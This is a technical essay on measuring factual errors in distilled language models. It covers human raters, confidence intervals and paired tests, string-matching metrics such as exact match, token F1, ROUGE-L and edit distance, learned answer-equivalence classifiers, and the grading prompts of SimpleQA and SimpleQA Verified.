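### Crowd raters and the imitation models

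Hiding the models' names doesn't help much if graders aren't asked about facts. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, when Alpaca and similar models seemed to have nearly caught up with their teachers. They trained student models, starting from GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 or 13 billion), on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online.

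In a blind human evaluation, crowd workers compared two responses to each of 255 prompts, one from ChatGPT and one from a student model, shown in random order. They chose the better response or called it a tie. Three of the 71 workers rated each pair. They rated about 70% of the student models' responses as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

Gudibande and colleagues also tested the students closed-book on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with short answers. The scores are percentages of exact matches.

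| Training on ChatGPT's text | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of conversations | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of the test | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Training on the broad mix that impressed the crowd workers had lowered both student models' scores but greatly changed their style. GPT-4 judged that 57% of the original LLaMA's responses had an authoritative tone, compared with 98% after training on the largest mix, the same share as for ChatGPT. The researchers concluded that the student models reproduced ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge, and that crowd workers without expertise or much time had missed the errors.

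The evidence that raters missed errors is indirect. The crowd workers judged overall quality on a wide range of prompts, while the factual test used different questions, so nobody counted how many false statements the raters accepted. A student might deserve a good rating for following instructions even if it has little factual knowledge. Part of the fall from 17 to 10 may also come from the scoring, because an exact match requires the bare answer, and a student trained on chatty conversations may put the right name inside a sentence and score zero. Training on short answers would correct that habit, which could explain some of the gain in the last row. Still, there is no sign that broadly imitating ChatGPT gave the students any new facts, and a preference vote would not have revealed this.

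### Whether fluent wording hides errors from graders

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested whether a model's explanation helps a reader judge its answer. Nineteen university students who had passed a screening test judged 40 solutions to competition mathematics problems, half of them correct. For some solutions, participants saw only the final answer, and for others they also saw the model's explanation. They judged correctly 83.6% of the time without the explanation and 80.9% with it.

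That difference is too small to show that explanations mislead people. Each participant judged eight solutions of each kind, so the difference is about four verdicts out of 152. But there was no sign that the explanations helped either, although a reader could in principle have found the faulty step in them. Participants weren't allowed calculators or search engines, so the result applies to unaided judgment.

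For factual questions, Zhu and colleagues used grader models instead of people. A grader that accepted every answer would score only 50%. Rewriting the explanations to be more professional in tone, simpler or better structured made no consistent difference to the graders' scores. When a stronger model checked each claim and flagged the doubtful ones in the text, the scores rose by roughly 3 to 9 points on both factual tests, for all three small models that had written the answers.

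Some other evidence suggests that polished explanations make grading less reliable. Zhu and colleagues followed one eight-billion-parameter model through its training and looked at wrong answers to grade-school mathematics problems that grader models had missed when they saw only the answer. When the graders also saw the explanation, they caught 72% of these errors before the model had learned from preference comparisons and 60% afterwards. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) also reports that most grader models accepted fewer answers to Natural Questions when researchers interrupted the fluent reasoning with factual statements. Both results concern grader models, and people may respond differently.

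There is little direct evidence on whether fluent wording leads people to accept false answers to closed factual questions, but it would be unwise to assume that it doesn't. The *CrossHallu* annotators had instructions to judge content and not fluency, which adds no work but depends on people being able to follow them. A stronger safeguard is to have graders write down the specific name, date or number in the response and compare it with the reference before giving a verdict. This makes an error such as 1987 instead of 1989 easy to see, however confident the response sounds.

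### How much a sample can show

Sampling leaves uncertainty about the error rate even when the grading is perfect. Suppose a grader reads 50 randomly chosen responses and finds no errors. If the student's true error rate were $r$, the chance of this would be $(1-r)^{50}$. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound of $r \approx 0.058$, or about 6%. A student that gets one answer in 20 wrong would still have about an 8% chance of producing a sample with no errors. For larger samples without errors, the upper bound is approximately three divided by the number of responses.

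When the grader does find errors, a 95% Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the true rate. For an observed rate $\hat{p}$ in $n$ responses, with $z = 1.96$, its two ends are

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

If graders find 5 errors in 50 responses, the student model's observed error rate is 10%, and the confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 4% to 21%. Narrowing that interval to about three points either side of 10% takes nearly 400 responses.

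The 400 responses have to be to different questions. Five answers to each of 80 questions contain much less information, because a student model that hasn't learned a fact will probably get it wrong all five times. The interval also doesn't account for grading mistakes. If graders count every abstention as an error, a larger sample will give a more precise estimate of errors and abstentions combined, not of errors alone.

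Comparing two student models works best when both answer the same questions. Suppose each answers the same 200 questions, and both are right on 42 and both wrong on 132. Of the other 26, student A alone is right on 18 and student B alone is right on 8, so A has 60 correct answers and B has 50.

The exact paired test, a form of McNemar's test, uses only those 26 questions. If the students were equally good, each question would be as likely to favor one as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8, in either direction, is

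$$p = 2\sum_{k=18}^{26}\binom{26}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{26} \approx 0.08$$

This p-value is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so a lead of ten correct answers in 200 could plausibly be luck. Treating the two sets of responses as unrelated samples would give a p-value of about 0.26, because that calculation ignores that both students answered the same easy and hard questions. If the pattern held over 400 questions, with a split of 36 to 16, the paired p-value would drop below 0.01.

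The paired comparison in *Wrong with Confidence* is much less open to doubt. Among 469 pairs in which a model answered both versions of a question, the model was right only on the complete version in 97 and only on the incomplete version in 20, a difference that chance would almost never produce.

Studies in which people grade distilled models directly are often too small to give such clear results. In *Winning Big with Small Models* (Lewis, White and colleagues, 2025), three linguistics PhD students labeled 100 responses from each of seven models. The questions were about a Samsung television, and the models received a passage from its manual, so the task tested reading comprehension rather than closed-book recall. Any information that wasn't in the manual counted as a hallucination. All three graders agreed on 63% of the responses, and two of the three agreed on another 36%, in which case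 the majority label was used. When all three differed, on about three of the 700 responses, the most serious label was used.

The graders found hallucinations in 13 responses from the original eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, 9 from a copy trained on questions and answers written by GPT-4o, and 7 from a version trained on text that Llama 3 had written and GPT-4o had cleaned. The drop from 13 to 9, almost a third, could be due to chance. Lewis and colleagues report only the totals, so the exact paired test needs an assumption about how the errors overlap. In the case most favorable to distillation, the student fixed four of the original model's hallucinations and added none, and even then the p-value would be 0.125. The gap between 9 and 7 is smaller, so we can't tell from these counts whether a student hallucinates less after learning from GPT-4o or from its own corrected text.

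## How string-matching rules score wrong numbers and garbled names

People can grade a few hundred responses, but a short script can score thousands in seconds by the same rule, which makes large samples practical. However, the script compares only characters or words, and a wrong year can differ from the right one by a single digit. The common rules each fail differently on numbers and names.

### Normalisation and exact match

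Most scripts normalise the response and the reference answer before comparing them, which means removing differences that shouldn't matter. The usual method comes from *SQuAD* (2016), a set of more than 100,000 reading-comprehension questions. It ignores punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and the standard script also converts everything to lower case, so "The Beatles." and "beatles" become the same string.

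Normalisation can also cause errors. Deleting punctuation turns "3.5" into "35" and "-5" into "5", so a response that is wrong by a factor of ten can match the reference. Normalisation also turns "Napoleon's" into "napoleons", which doesn't match "Napoleon".

Exact match gives a response $r$ full credit if its normalised form $n(r)$ equals that of any reference answer $a$ in the accepted list $A$:

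$$\text{EM}(r, A) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } n(r) = n(a) \text{ for some } a \in A \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Exact match almost never accepts a wrong number or name, apart from accidents such as "3.5" matching "35" once punctuation is stripped. But it rejects many correct answers. If the reference is "25", the response "25 games" scores zero. *SQuAD* scored one person's answers against other people's answers to the same questions, and only 77.0% matched exactly. Most mismatches came from inessential words, such as "movement of the monsoon trough" for "monsoon trough".

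### Token F1

Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision is the share of the response's words that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the response. Token F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times \text{shared words}}{\text{words in response} + \text{words in reference}}$$

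If there are several reference answers, the script keeps the highest score.

If the reference is "12 March 1978" and a student model answers "12 March 1987", two of the three words match, so precision, recall and token F1 are all 0.67. The correct answer "25 games", scored against the reference "25", has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its token F1 is also 0.67. An evaluator therefore cannot set a token F1 cut-off that accepts "25 games" and rejects the wrong date.

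Names have the same problem. If the correct answer is "Marie Curie", the misspelling "Marie Curry" and the different person "Pierre Curie" both score 0.5 because each matches one of the two words. An evaluator can't tell from the score whether the student made a spelling mistake or named the wrong person.

For *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022), Bulian, Buck and colleagues asked people to judge thousands of answers that didn't match the reference exactly. They found many acceptable answers at every level of token F1 above zero, so a score of 0.6 doesn't mean an answer is twice as correct as one that scores 0.3. In their examples, the wrong answer "P is not equal to NP" scores over 0.8 against "NP is not equal to co-NP", while "0.5–1.4 m" scores zero against the identical range "50–140 cm".

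### Containment

Containment asks whether the reference appears anywhere in the response:

$$\text{Contain}(r, A) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } n(a) \text{ occurs inside } n(r) \text{ for some } a \in A \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Containment, which checks whether the reference appears in the response, gives full credit to "25 games" when the reference is "25" and to a long sentence that includes the right name. This suits models that give long answers. However, a script that compares characters will also find "25" inside "1925" and "Niger" inside "Nigeria". Requiring whole words prevents both errors, but still accepts "Pierre Curie, the husband of Marie Curie" when the correct answer is "Marie Curie". A student model that lists every year from 1930 to 1939 will also pass if the right year is among them. Unlike SimpleQA's rule, containment doesn't check whether the rest of the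 response contradicts the reference.

Aji and Cohn (2025) scored closed-book questions in *LORAXBENCH*, a benchmark for Indonesian languages, by containment, which counts a response as correct if it contains the reference answer. They call this rule "exact-match", so readers have to check a score's definition as well as its name. They also warn that the rule may be too strict. The smallest model they tested, a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen, scored about 2–3% in Javanese, Sundanese and Madurese. If one response in 100 contained the reference by chance, those matches would account for a third to a half of the score.

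### ROUGE-L and its use in distillation papers

To calculate ROUGE-L, write $L$ for the length of the longest sequence of words, with or without gaps, that the response and the reference share in the same order. Write $|r|$ for the number of words in the response and $|a|$ for the number in the reference. In its usual balanced form,

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{|r| + |a|}$$

Papers often multiply the result by 100.

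If the reference is the ten-word sentence "The old stone bridge over the river opened in 1932", a student that copies it but writes "1934" has nine of the ten words in order and scores 0.9. The correct answer "1932" on its own scores only 2 × 1 / (1 + 10), or about 0.18. A correct date can also lose points for word order. Against "12 March 1978", "March 12, 1978" scores 0.67, the same as the wrong date "12 March 1987".

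These weaknesses matter because ROUGE-L is a standard score in research on distillation. In *MiniLLM*, Gu and colleagues used it to choose training settings and as one of their main measures on five test sets. In the DRKL paper, Luong and colleagues saved the version of each student with the highest ROUGE-L on validation questions, which could discard a more factually accurate version because its wording was further from the reference. *DistiLLM* (2024) and *What Should Feature Distillation Transfer in LLMs?* (2025) report ROUGE-L on the same five sets as *MiniLLM*, and *DistiLLM* adds GPT-4 scores on three of them. Outside distillation, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) also uses ROUGE-L as its main measure, partly because ranking a fixed list of options doesn't reflect how people use these models.

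Gu and colleagues justify ROUGE-L by citing *Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022), a collection of more than 1,600 language tasks. An appendix to that paper compares ROUGE-L with accuracy on classification tasks, whose reference answers are very short, and finds that the two rise and fall together. This isn't surprising, because when both response and reference are a single word, ROUGE-L can only be 1 or 0, just like exact match. The appendix leaves open how well ROUGE-L reflects performance on other tasks. For two of the five test sets, Gu and colleagues' main results use only questions whose references have a length of 11 or more, so they exclude the short answers for which that check is most relevant. (They analyse the shorter ones separately.)

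*Tuna* (2023) cites a stronger result from *Super-NaturalInstructions*, a correlation of 0.998 between ROUGE-L and human evaluation. A correlation that high almost certainly comes from comparing models' average scores. ROUGE-L could rank models well and still give 0.9 to a response with the wrong year.

The *MiniLLM* results suggest that ROUGE-L measures something other than knowledge. A GPT-2 student with 760 million parameters scored 37.7 on Unnatural Instructions, while its teacher, with twice as many parameters, scored 31.8. Gu and colleagues suspect that ordinary training left the teacher worse at continuing from its own text, which would be a difference in writing rather than in stored facts. On the Vicuna questions, the same student scored higher than its teacher on ROUGE-L (18.3 to 16.3) but lower when GPT-4 graded the answers (45.7 to 48.6). ChatGPT wrote the reference answers for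 that set, so ROUGE-L partly measured how closely each model's wording resembled ChatGPT's.

*DistiLLM* shows a similar mismatch between two students trained with the *MiniLLM* method. Their GPT-4 scores on the Vicuna questions were 19.39 and 23.81, but their ROUGE-L scores were almost identical, at 16.97 and 16.89.

### Edit distance

The rules that compare whole words treat "Curry" and "Einstein" as equally different from "Curie". Edit distance compares characters instead. The most common version, Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. A script calculates it by filling in a table, where $D(i,j)$ is the distance between the first $i$ characters of the reference and the first $j$ characters of the response:

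$$D(i,j) = \min \begin{cases} D(i-1,\,j) + 1 & \text{(delete a character)} \\ D(i,\,j-1) + 1 & \text{(insert a character)} \\ D(i-1,\,j-1) + c & \text{(keep or substitute)} \end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is 0 if the two characters are the same and 1 if they differ. The table starts with $D(i,0) = i$ and $D(0,j) = j$. Dividing the final distance by the length of the longer string and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity between 0 and 1.

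"Marie Curry" is two substitutions away from "Marie Curie", for a similarity of 0.82. "Pierre Curie" is four edits away, for a similarity of 0.67. Edit distance therefore separates the misspelling from the wrong person, which token F1 can't do. It also rates "Wislana Szymborowska" as close to "Wisława Szymborska", although the names share no complete word.

The table compares the rules on these and other examples after normalisation. Exact match gives zero to every response in it.

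| Reference | Response | Is it right? | Token F1 | Containment (characters) | ROUGE-L | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March 1978 | 12 March 1987 | No | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 12 March 1978 | March 12, 1978 | Yes | 1.00 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 25 | 25 games | Yes | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 25 | 1925 | No | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Marie Curie | Marie Curry | Garbled name | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
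| Marie Curie | Pierre Curie | No | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Wisława Szymborska | Wislana Szymborowska | Garbled name | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Joe Biden | Joseph Biden | Yes | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| George W. Bush | George H. W. Bush | No | 0.86 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

A wrong answer has the highest edit similarity in the table because the names of the two presidents Bush, father and son, differ by one initial. Edit distance is even less useful for numbers. "1979" and "2978" are each one edit away from "1978", but the first is off by one year and the second by a thousand. Edit distance also can't match two names for the same person that share few letters, such as "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens".

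Edit distance works better for sorting wrong answers than for deciding whether an answer is correct. A script can collect responses that fail exact match but closely resemble the reference, then look each one up in a list of known people and places. A response that appears on the list, such as "George H. W. Bush", is probably a wrong entity, while one that doesn't, such as "Wislana Szymborowska", is probably a garbled name. A person still needs to check the results, since a misspelling can match someone else's real name.

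### Classifiers trained to judge equivalence

Whether two strings mean the same thing can depend on the question. If the reference answer is "secondary school teachers", then "secondary school" is a complete answer to a question about which teachers are retiring, but not to a question about schools. Bulian and colleagues therefore trained BEM (BERT matching), a classifier that also takes the question as input. It starts from BERT, a small language model from 2018.

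To build BEM's training data, raters judged 9,090 answers that question-answering models had given to *SQuAD* questions and that differed from the reference. They counted an answer as equivalent if it conveyed at least as much relevant information as the reference and added nothing misleading or superfluous. BEM takes the question, the reference and the response, and returns the probability that the response is equivalent. The cut-off is usually 0.5.

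BEM's training answers came from models that copied them from a passage, so it had little chance to learn about invented details. Bulian and colleagues found in a small experiment that BEM generally accepts answers with an added middle name or a more precise date, even if nothing supports the addition. If the reference is "1978" and a student model invents a day and month to answer "12 March 1978", BEM will probably accept it. This makes BEM a poor tool for finding hallucinated details in otherwise correct answers.

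Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024), in *CFMatch*, found that BEM also accepted "Wednesday" for "Thursday" and "more" for "less", pairs of words that appear in similar contexts. Their own much simpler classifier, CFMatch, is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. The features are the words of the response, reference and question, plus token F1, precision and recall. The classifier takes up less than one megabyte.

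The classifier's training data combined BEM's 9,090 examples with 1,688 answers that the researchers had judged and 3,989 examples that GPT-4 wrote using rules from quiz competitions. GPT-4 had particular trouble with numbers. For example, it treated "2008-2010" and "2010" as equivalent. The researchers checked 300 of its examples, mostly about numbers and dates, and had to change 180 of the verdicts, even though GPT-4 had already reviewed its own work. Without these corrections, the classifier could have learned the same mistakes.

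*PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024), the successor to CFMatch from the same researchers, adds two small classifiers that predict the type of question, such as "who" or "when", and which of seven rules applies. One rule accepts well-known aliases, for example, and another requires exact dates and numbers unless the question asks for an approximation. A final classifier then uses these predictions, the words and the overlap scores to label the response correct or incorrect.

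This lets PEDANTS treat answers with equal scores differently. "Joseph Biden" has a token F1 of 0.5 against "Joe Biden", and so does "2021" against "Jan 20, 2021" for a question about when Biden became president, but the name should be marked correct and the date incorrect. Precision and recall can also help. "25 games" and "12 March 1987" have the same token F1, but only "25 games" has a recall of 1, because it includes everything in the reference.

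Another PEDANTS rule accepts extra information that doesn't contradict the reference. In the CFMatch version, "August 3, 2009" is a correct answer where the reference is "2009". Neither classifier can check whether 3 August is right, so an invented day would also pass. For words outside its training data, such as "cold" and "chilly", PEDANTS does little more than count shared words.

Li and colleagues report that PEDANTS scores 10,000 responses in about a minute on an ordinary processor, while exact match and token F1 take about three seconds. GPT-4 took 140 minutes and cost about $120.

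### Repairing the rules for names and numbers

For names, evaluators usually lengthen the list of accepted answers. *CFMatch* added aliases from Wikidata, a public database of people, places and things, to both references and responses. The exact-match score of Flan-T5 XL, a three-billion-parameter model, rose from 60.4% to 64.8% on HotpotQA, a set of questions with supporting passages. Its score on Natural Questions rose by less than one point.

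Alias lists take time to collect and need updating. They can also introduce errors if the script adds aliases to both the model's answer and the reference answer, then accepts any match. Such a script would treat the two presidents Bush as the same man, because both are called "George Bush". Aliases don't help with garbled names, since few lists include misspellings like "Szymborowska" for "Szymborska".

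For numbers, the script can convert both answers to values before comparing them. A parser that reads "12 March 1978" and "March 12, 1978" as the same date will accept either format but reject a date with the year 1987. It can also read "twenty-five" as 25 and convert 0.5 metres to 50 centimetres. The script has to parse the answers before normalisation removes decimal points and minus signs. Some formats remain ambiguous. The date "03/04/1978" means 4 March in the United States and 3 April in Britain, and "1.500" can mean one and a half or fifteen hundred.

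Once the script has a value $x$ for the response and $y$ for the reference, it can allow a tolerance band:

$$|x - y| \le \tau\,|y|$$

A 5% band ($\tau = 0.05$) is reasonable for a city's population, where sources differ. But it would accept any year from 1880 to 2076 when the correct answer is 1978, and any count from 84 to 92 for the 88 keys of a piano. Years and exact counts need a tolerance of zero, so someone has to decide which kind of number each answer is. Ideally they do this before anyone sees the responses, because a band chosen afterwards can favor one student model.

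Evaluators can also report separate scores for dates, other numbers, people and places. *SQuAD* did this with an early question-answering system, which had a token F1 of 72.1% on dates but only 56.2% on people. A single average would not have shown that difference. Evaluators who separate the types can also apply number parsing to dates and alias lists to people. However, each type then has a smaller sample. If 400 questions divide evenly into four types, the 95% interval for an observed error rate of 10% widens to about 6% to 17% for each type.

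### Why the format of an answer matters for small students

The student models that Gudibande and colleagues trained on ChatGPT conversations may have lost exact-match credit partly because they answered in full sentences. Token F1 reduces this penalty but doesn't remove it. If the reference is "1932", the correct response "The bridge opened in 1932" scores only 0.4. Small student models also lose credit when they continue with a new question, or when they repeat themselves without reaching an answer, as the one that counted Janet's eggs did.

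The Natural Questions scores in *CFMatch* show how much the matching rule can matter. The models answered without a passage, and each figure is the percentage of responses that a method accepted. The cut-off for token F1 was 0.5. The BERT classifier is a close copy of BEM, trained on the same data.

| Model | Exact match | Token F1 | CFMatch | BERT classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 24.4 | 30.8 | 68.9 | 80.2 |
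| LLaMA 2 7B | 4.4 | 6.3 | 51.6 | 82.8 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 10.8 | 15.0 | 28.8 | 23.1 |

LLaMA 2 ranks last under exact match and first under the BERT classifier, on the same responses. Li and colleagues prefer the classifiers' rankings because LLaMA 2 is newer and larger than Flan-T5. That is a weak argument, since it judges the scoring method by whether the expected model wins. Exact match almost certainly underestimates LLaMA 2, which tends to answer in full sentences. But the classifier's score of 82.8% isn't credible for a model of that size. The classifier was trained on short copied answers and probably accepts many long responses that are wrong.

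Evaluators can reduce the problem by asking every model for a short answer and extracting the name or number from the response before scoring it. Extraction can also fail: a script that takes the last number in "The bridge opened in 1932 after 4 years of work" scores "4" instead of "1932". Reports are therefore more useful when they give scores with and without extraction for both the student and an undistilled control, along with the share of responses from which the script could extract nothing. If the student trails the control only when scored without extraction, distillation has probably changed how it phrases its answers rather than which facts it can recall.

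## How grader models apply a reference answer

Evaluators often use a language model as a grader model because it can usually recognise a correct answer however it is worded. They prompt it to judge a response, usually including the reference answer in the prompt. The verdicts depend on the prompt's rules, and a small change to those rules can lead the grader to mark an invented number as correct or a string of nonsense as an abstention.

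### One grading call

Many graders use or adapt the SimpleQA prompt, which *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) prints in full. For each question, a script fills in a template with the question, the reference answer and the student's response. The rest of the template is fixed and contains sample answers for each grade, followed by rules for numbers, names and omitted details. The template ends with an instruction to reply with a single letter, A for correct, B for incorrect or C for not attempted. The grader gives no explanation and doesn't search the web.

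Wei and colleagues define the three grades by two tests.

| Grade | Does the response contain the whole reference answer? | Does it contradict the reference answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | No |
| Incorrect | Yes or no | Yes |
| Not attempted | No | No |

These definitions don't settle every case. One sample question in the prompt asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, Malia and Sasha. The prompt lists the answer "Malia" as incorrect, although it is incomplete and contradicts nothing, which makes it not attempted under the definitions. The prompt does list a response as not attempted when it names Malia and expresses uncertainty about the other child. The grader therefore has to generalise from the examples as well as the definitions.

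Sometimes the grader returns no usable letter. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) counts such questions as not attempted, which credits the student with an abstention it never made. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy* for Inspect, its evaluation software, leaves these questions out of the score and reports how many there were. That seems fairer, because the failure is the grader's.

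The verdict can also depend on the grader's settings. The defaults in Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified* are GPT-4o at a temperature of 0.5 for the original test and GPT-4.1 at 1.0 for the revised one. A temperature above zero adds randomness to the choice of each token, so the same response can receive a different verdict on a second run. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) averages three grades per response to reduce this variation and adds an "unknown" grade for uncertain cases.

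A grader's own knowledge can also override the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told graders to judge by the reference supplied. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o gave the right verdict 98.5% of the time with the original references and 49.8% with randomly swapped ones. Half of the responses matched the swapped reference, so a grader that rejected everything would have scored 50%. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Random swaps are an extreme test, and GPT-4o did better when the wrong reference was plausible. But the results suggest that when a benchmark's reference answer is wrong, graders may differ in whether they follow it or rely on their own knowledge.

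### How Wei and colleagues built SimpleQA

To make the questions easy to grade, Wei and colleagues required writers to ask "which city" instead of "where", and "what year" or "what date" instead of "when". Dates make up 32.8% of the reference answers, people 24.1%, numbers 15.3%, places 9.9% and other answers 18.0%. Because nearly three quarters are dates, people or numbers, the set is well suited to finding wrong dates, garbled names and invented numbers.

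It is also deliberately hard. Writers saw how four OpenAI models answered each question and could keep it only if at least one answer was wrong. Late in the process, Wei and colleagues replaced one of the four models with the weaker GPT-3.5, so that some questions would be easy enough to distinguish between smaller models.

The estimated error rate of about 3% comes from the check in which a third person answered 1,000 of the questions. The grader model marked 56 of those answers as incorrect, and Wei and colleagues read all of them. The grader had wrongly rejected 15, seven were incomplete, and six contradicted the source the person cited. The other 28 were marked incorrect because of faults in the questions or reference answers. For example, two reputable websites gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve, and John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared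 at the same exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

The estimate assumes that the grader accepted no wrong answers, since nobody reread the other 944. It would also miss a faulty reference if the third person relied on the same mistaken website as the first two.

### Names, numbers and added details

Under the original prompt, the grader should not punish typos in a person's name "if it's clearly the same name". For example, "Hyoong Won Choong" is correct for Hyung Won Chung. Many garbled names count as correct under this rule. "Wislana Szymborowska" would probably pass, though graders could reasonably disagree about whether it is clearly the same name. The grader should also accept a first name alone when the question makes the surname obvious, such as "Michelle" for Barack Obama's wife.

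Accepting misspelled names makes sense when measuring a student's factual recall, because a model that writes "Hyoong Won Choong" has evidently retrieved the right person. But the final score doesn't show how often a student misspells names. To measure that, an evaluator has to recheck the responses marked correct, perhaps using edit distance to find misspellings. The rule also covers only people's names, so the treatment of a misspelled town depends on the grader. *SimpleVQA* (2025), which adapts the prompt for questions about images, also accepts different translations of a name if they clearly refer to the same person.

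A numerical answer must be correct to the last significant figure of the reference. If the reference is 120k, 115k and 124k are correct because they round to 120k, and 113k is incorrect because it rounds to 110k. "Around 100k" counts as not attempted because it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference. The strictness of the rule depends on how precisely someone wrote the reference. A reference of 120k allows an error of several thousand, but one of 8,282 allows none.

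The prompt also contradicts its own rule in another example, which accepts "1.75" for a height of 1.73 m because the question already specifies metres. The answer doesn't need the unit, but 1.75 doesn't round to 1.73. This example could lead a grader to accept numbers that are merely close.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a set of 6,000 questions from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, keeps both the rule and the height example. It sensibly requires an exact match for version numbers and other identifiers, and it adds a fourth grade for partial answers. But its examples conflict too. "100.2 million" is correct when the reference is 100 million, but "28.1 million" is only partly correct when the reference is 28 million, because the answer gives more detail than necessary.

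Added details are acceptable if they don't contradict the reference. One sample answer marked correct names Obama's daughters and adds their dates of birth. The dates are right, but the reference doesn't include them, so invented dates would pass too, as the false founding date did in the Canberra example.

*Cortex* (2026) uses a much shorter prompt under the SimpleQA name, which tells the grader to mark any response that "adds a false claim" as incorrect. The reference answer doesn't include the date Canberra was founded, so the grader would catch the Canberra error only if it had learned the correct date in training. Because the prompts differ, a "SimpleQA" score from *Cortex* isn't strictly comparable with one from the original prompt.

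### SimpleQA Verified

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) reduced SimpleQA to 1,000 questions and rewrote parts of the grading prompt. They removed near-duplicates, including most of 119 questions about the founding of Colombian municipalities, and balanced the topics and answer types. Then they compared each remaining reference answer with its listed sources and with answers from models that could search the web.

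The set began with 1,218 questions. A first pass over the questions with non-numeric answers removed 101 that were ambiguous or had more than one answer. A second pass over the questions with numeric answers removed 44 for which a source differed from the reference by more than 5%. This left 1,073 questions, about 12% fewer than at the start.

That is four times the error rate that Wei and colleagues estimated, but the figures don't necessarily conflict. When Haas and colleagues chose among similar questions, they preferred those that three leading models had all answered incorrectly. If a question's reference answer is faulty, even a model that knows the fact will be marked wrong, so preferring hard questions can raise the share of faulty ones.

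To find weaknesses in the prompt, Haas and colleagues collected responses from several models and had the grader mark each one ten times at a temperature of 2.0. This is high enough for a grader to change its verdict often when it has no clear preference. They then read the responses with the least consistent grades and found four common patterns:

- The response gives the right answer but adds information or corrects the question.
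- It gives a number close to the reference.
- It says that the information doesn't exist or is hard to find.
- It avoids answering without clearly declining.

In one unstable case, the question was how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour. The reference answer is 200, and a model answered 180. That is correct if 200 has one significant figure, since 180 rounds to 200, but incorrect if 200 has three. The grader had no information about which precision the writer intended.

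Grading the same response several times is easy and works well for finding ambiguous grading rules, but it can't reveal mistakes that the grader makes every time. If a grader accepts an invented middle name in all ten runs, the grades agree and the error goes undetected.

Haas and colleagues replaced the significant-figure rule with a range written into each reference answer. The reference answer for the longitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, is now "33.7738 (acceptable range: anything between 33.7586 and 33.8022)".

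| Kind of number | Allowed margin |
|---|---|
| Counts up to 50, and quantities that are exact by nature | None |
| Most quantities from 51 to 10,000 | About 1% |
| Most quantities above 10,000 | About 5% |

They set the range separately for each question, which was wise for the question about Lilongwe. A 1% margin would have covered about 36 kilometres on either side of the reference, but the range they chose is less than five kilometres wide in total.

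The new ranges are wider than the old rule allowed for precise references but can be narrower for rounded ones. With a reference of 8,282 United Nations volunteers, the new grader accepts 8,333, which the old one rejected. For the 120k example, the range is 118k to 122k, so 115k and 124k no longer pass. On the same 1,073 questions, adding ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's combined score, which rewards answering correctly and avoiding wrong answers, from 56.5 to 58.4.

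Ranges make grading more consistent, but they allow some invented numbers to pass. One question asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The reference answer is 2,111,578, and any answer from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157 passes, so a student model that made up "2,200,000" would be marked correct. In another accepted response, the student model wrote that organisers shortened a cycle race to 103 kilometres because of extreme heat. The distance is in the range, and the grader doesn't have to check the claim about the heat.

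The revised prompt has 1,124 words, up from 963. It keeps the rule about typos in names and makes explicit that added details don't affect the grade unless they contradict the reference. It also changes the grade for a list of guesses, such as "either Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia", from incorrect to not attempted, unless the response settles on one option. Haas and colleagues wanted to ensure that listing guesses earned no credit. The change does that, but it also removes these responses from the count of wrong answers.

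Grader prompts also differ in how they treat responses that list several possible answers. One of Jackson and colleagues' examples asks who first proposed a thought experiment about fake barns. The reference answer is Carl Ginet, and the response says that it doesn't know but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Jackson and colleagues grade this as "not attempted". A grader using the original SimpleQA prompt would probably mark it incorrect. The prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) doesn't allow "not attempted" for any response that makes a guess, and it tells the grader to accept responses that "cover" the correct answer, so a grader using it might mark the response correct.

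### KoSimpleQA and responses that answer nothing

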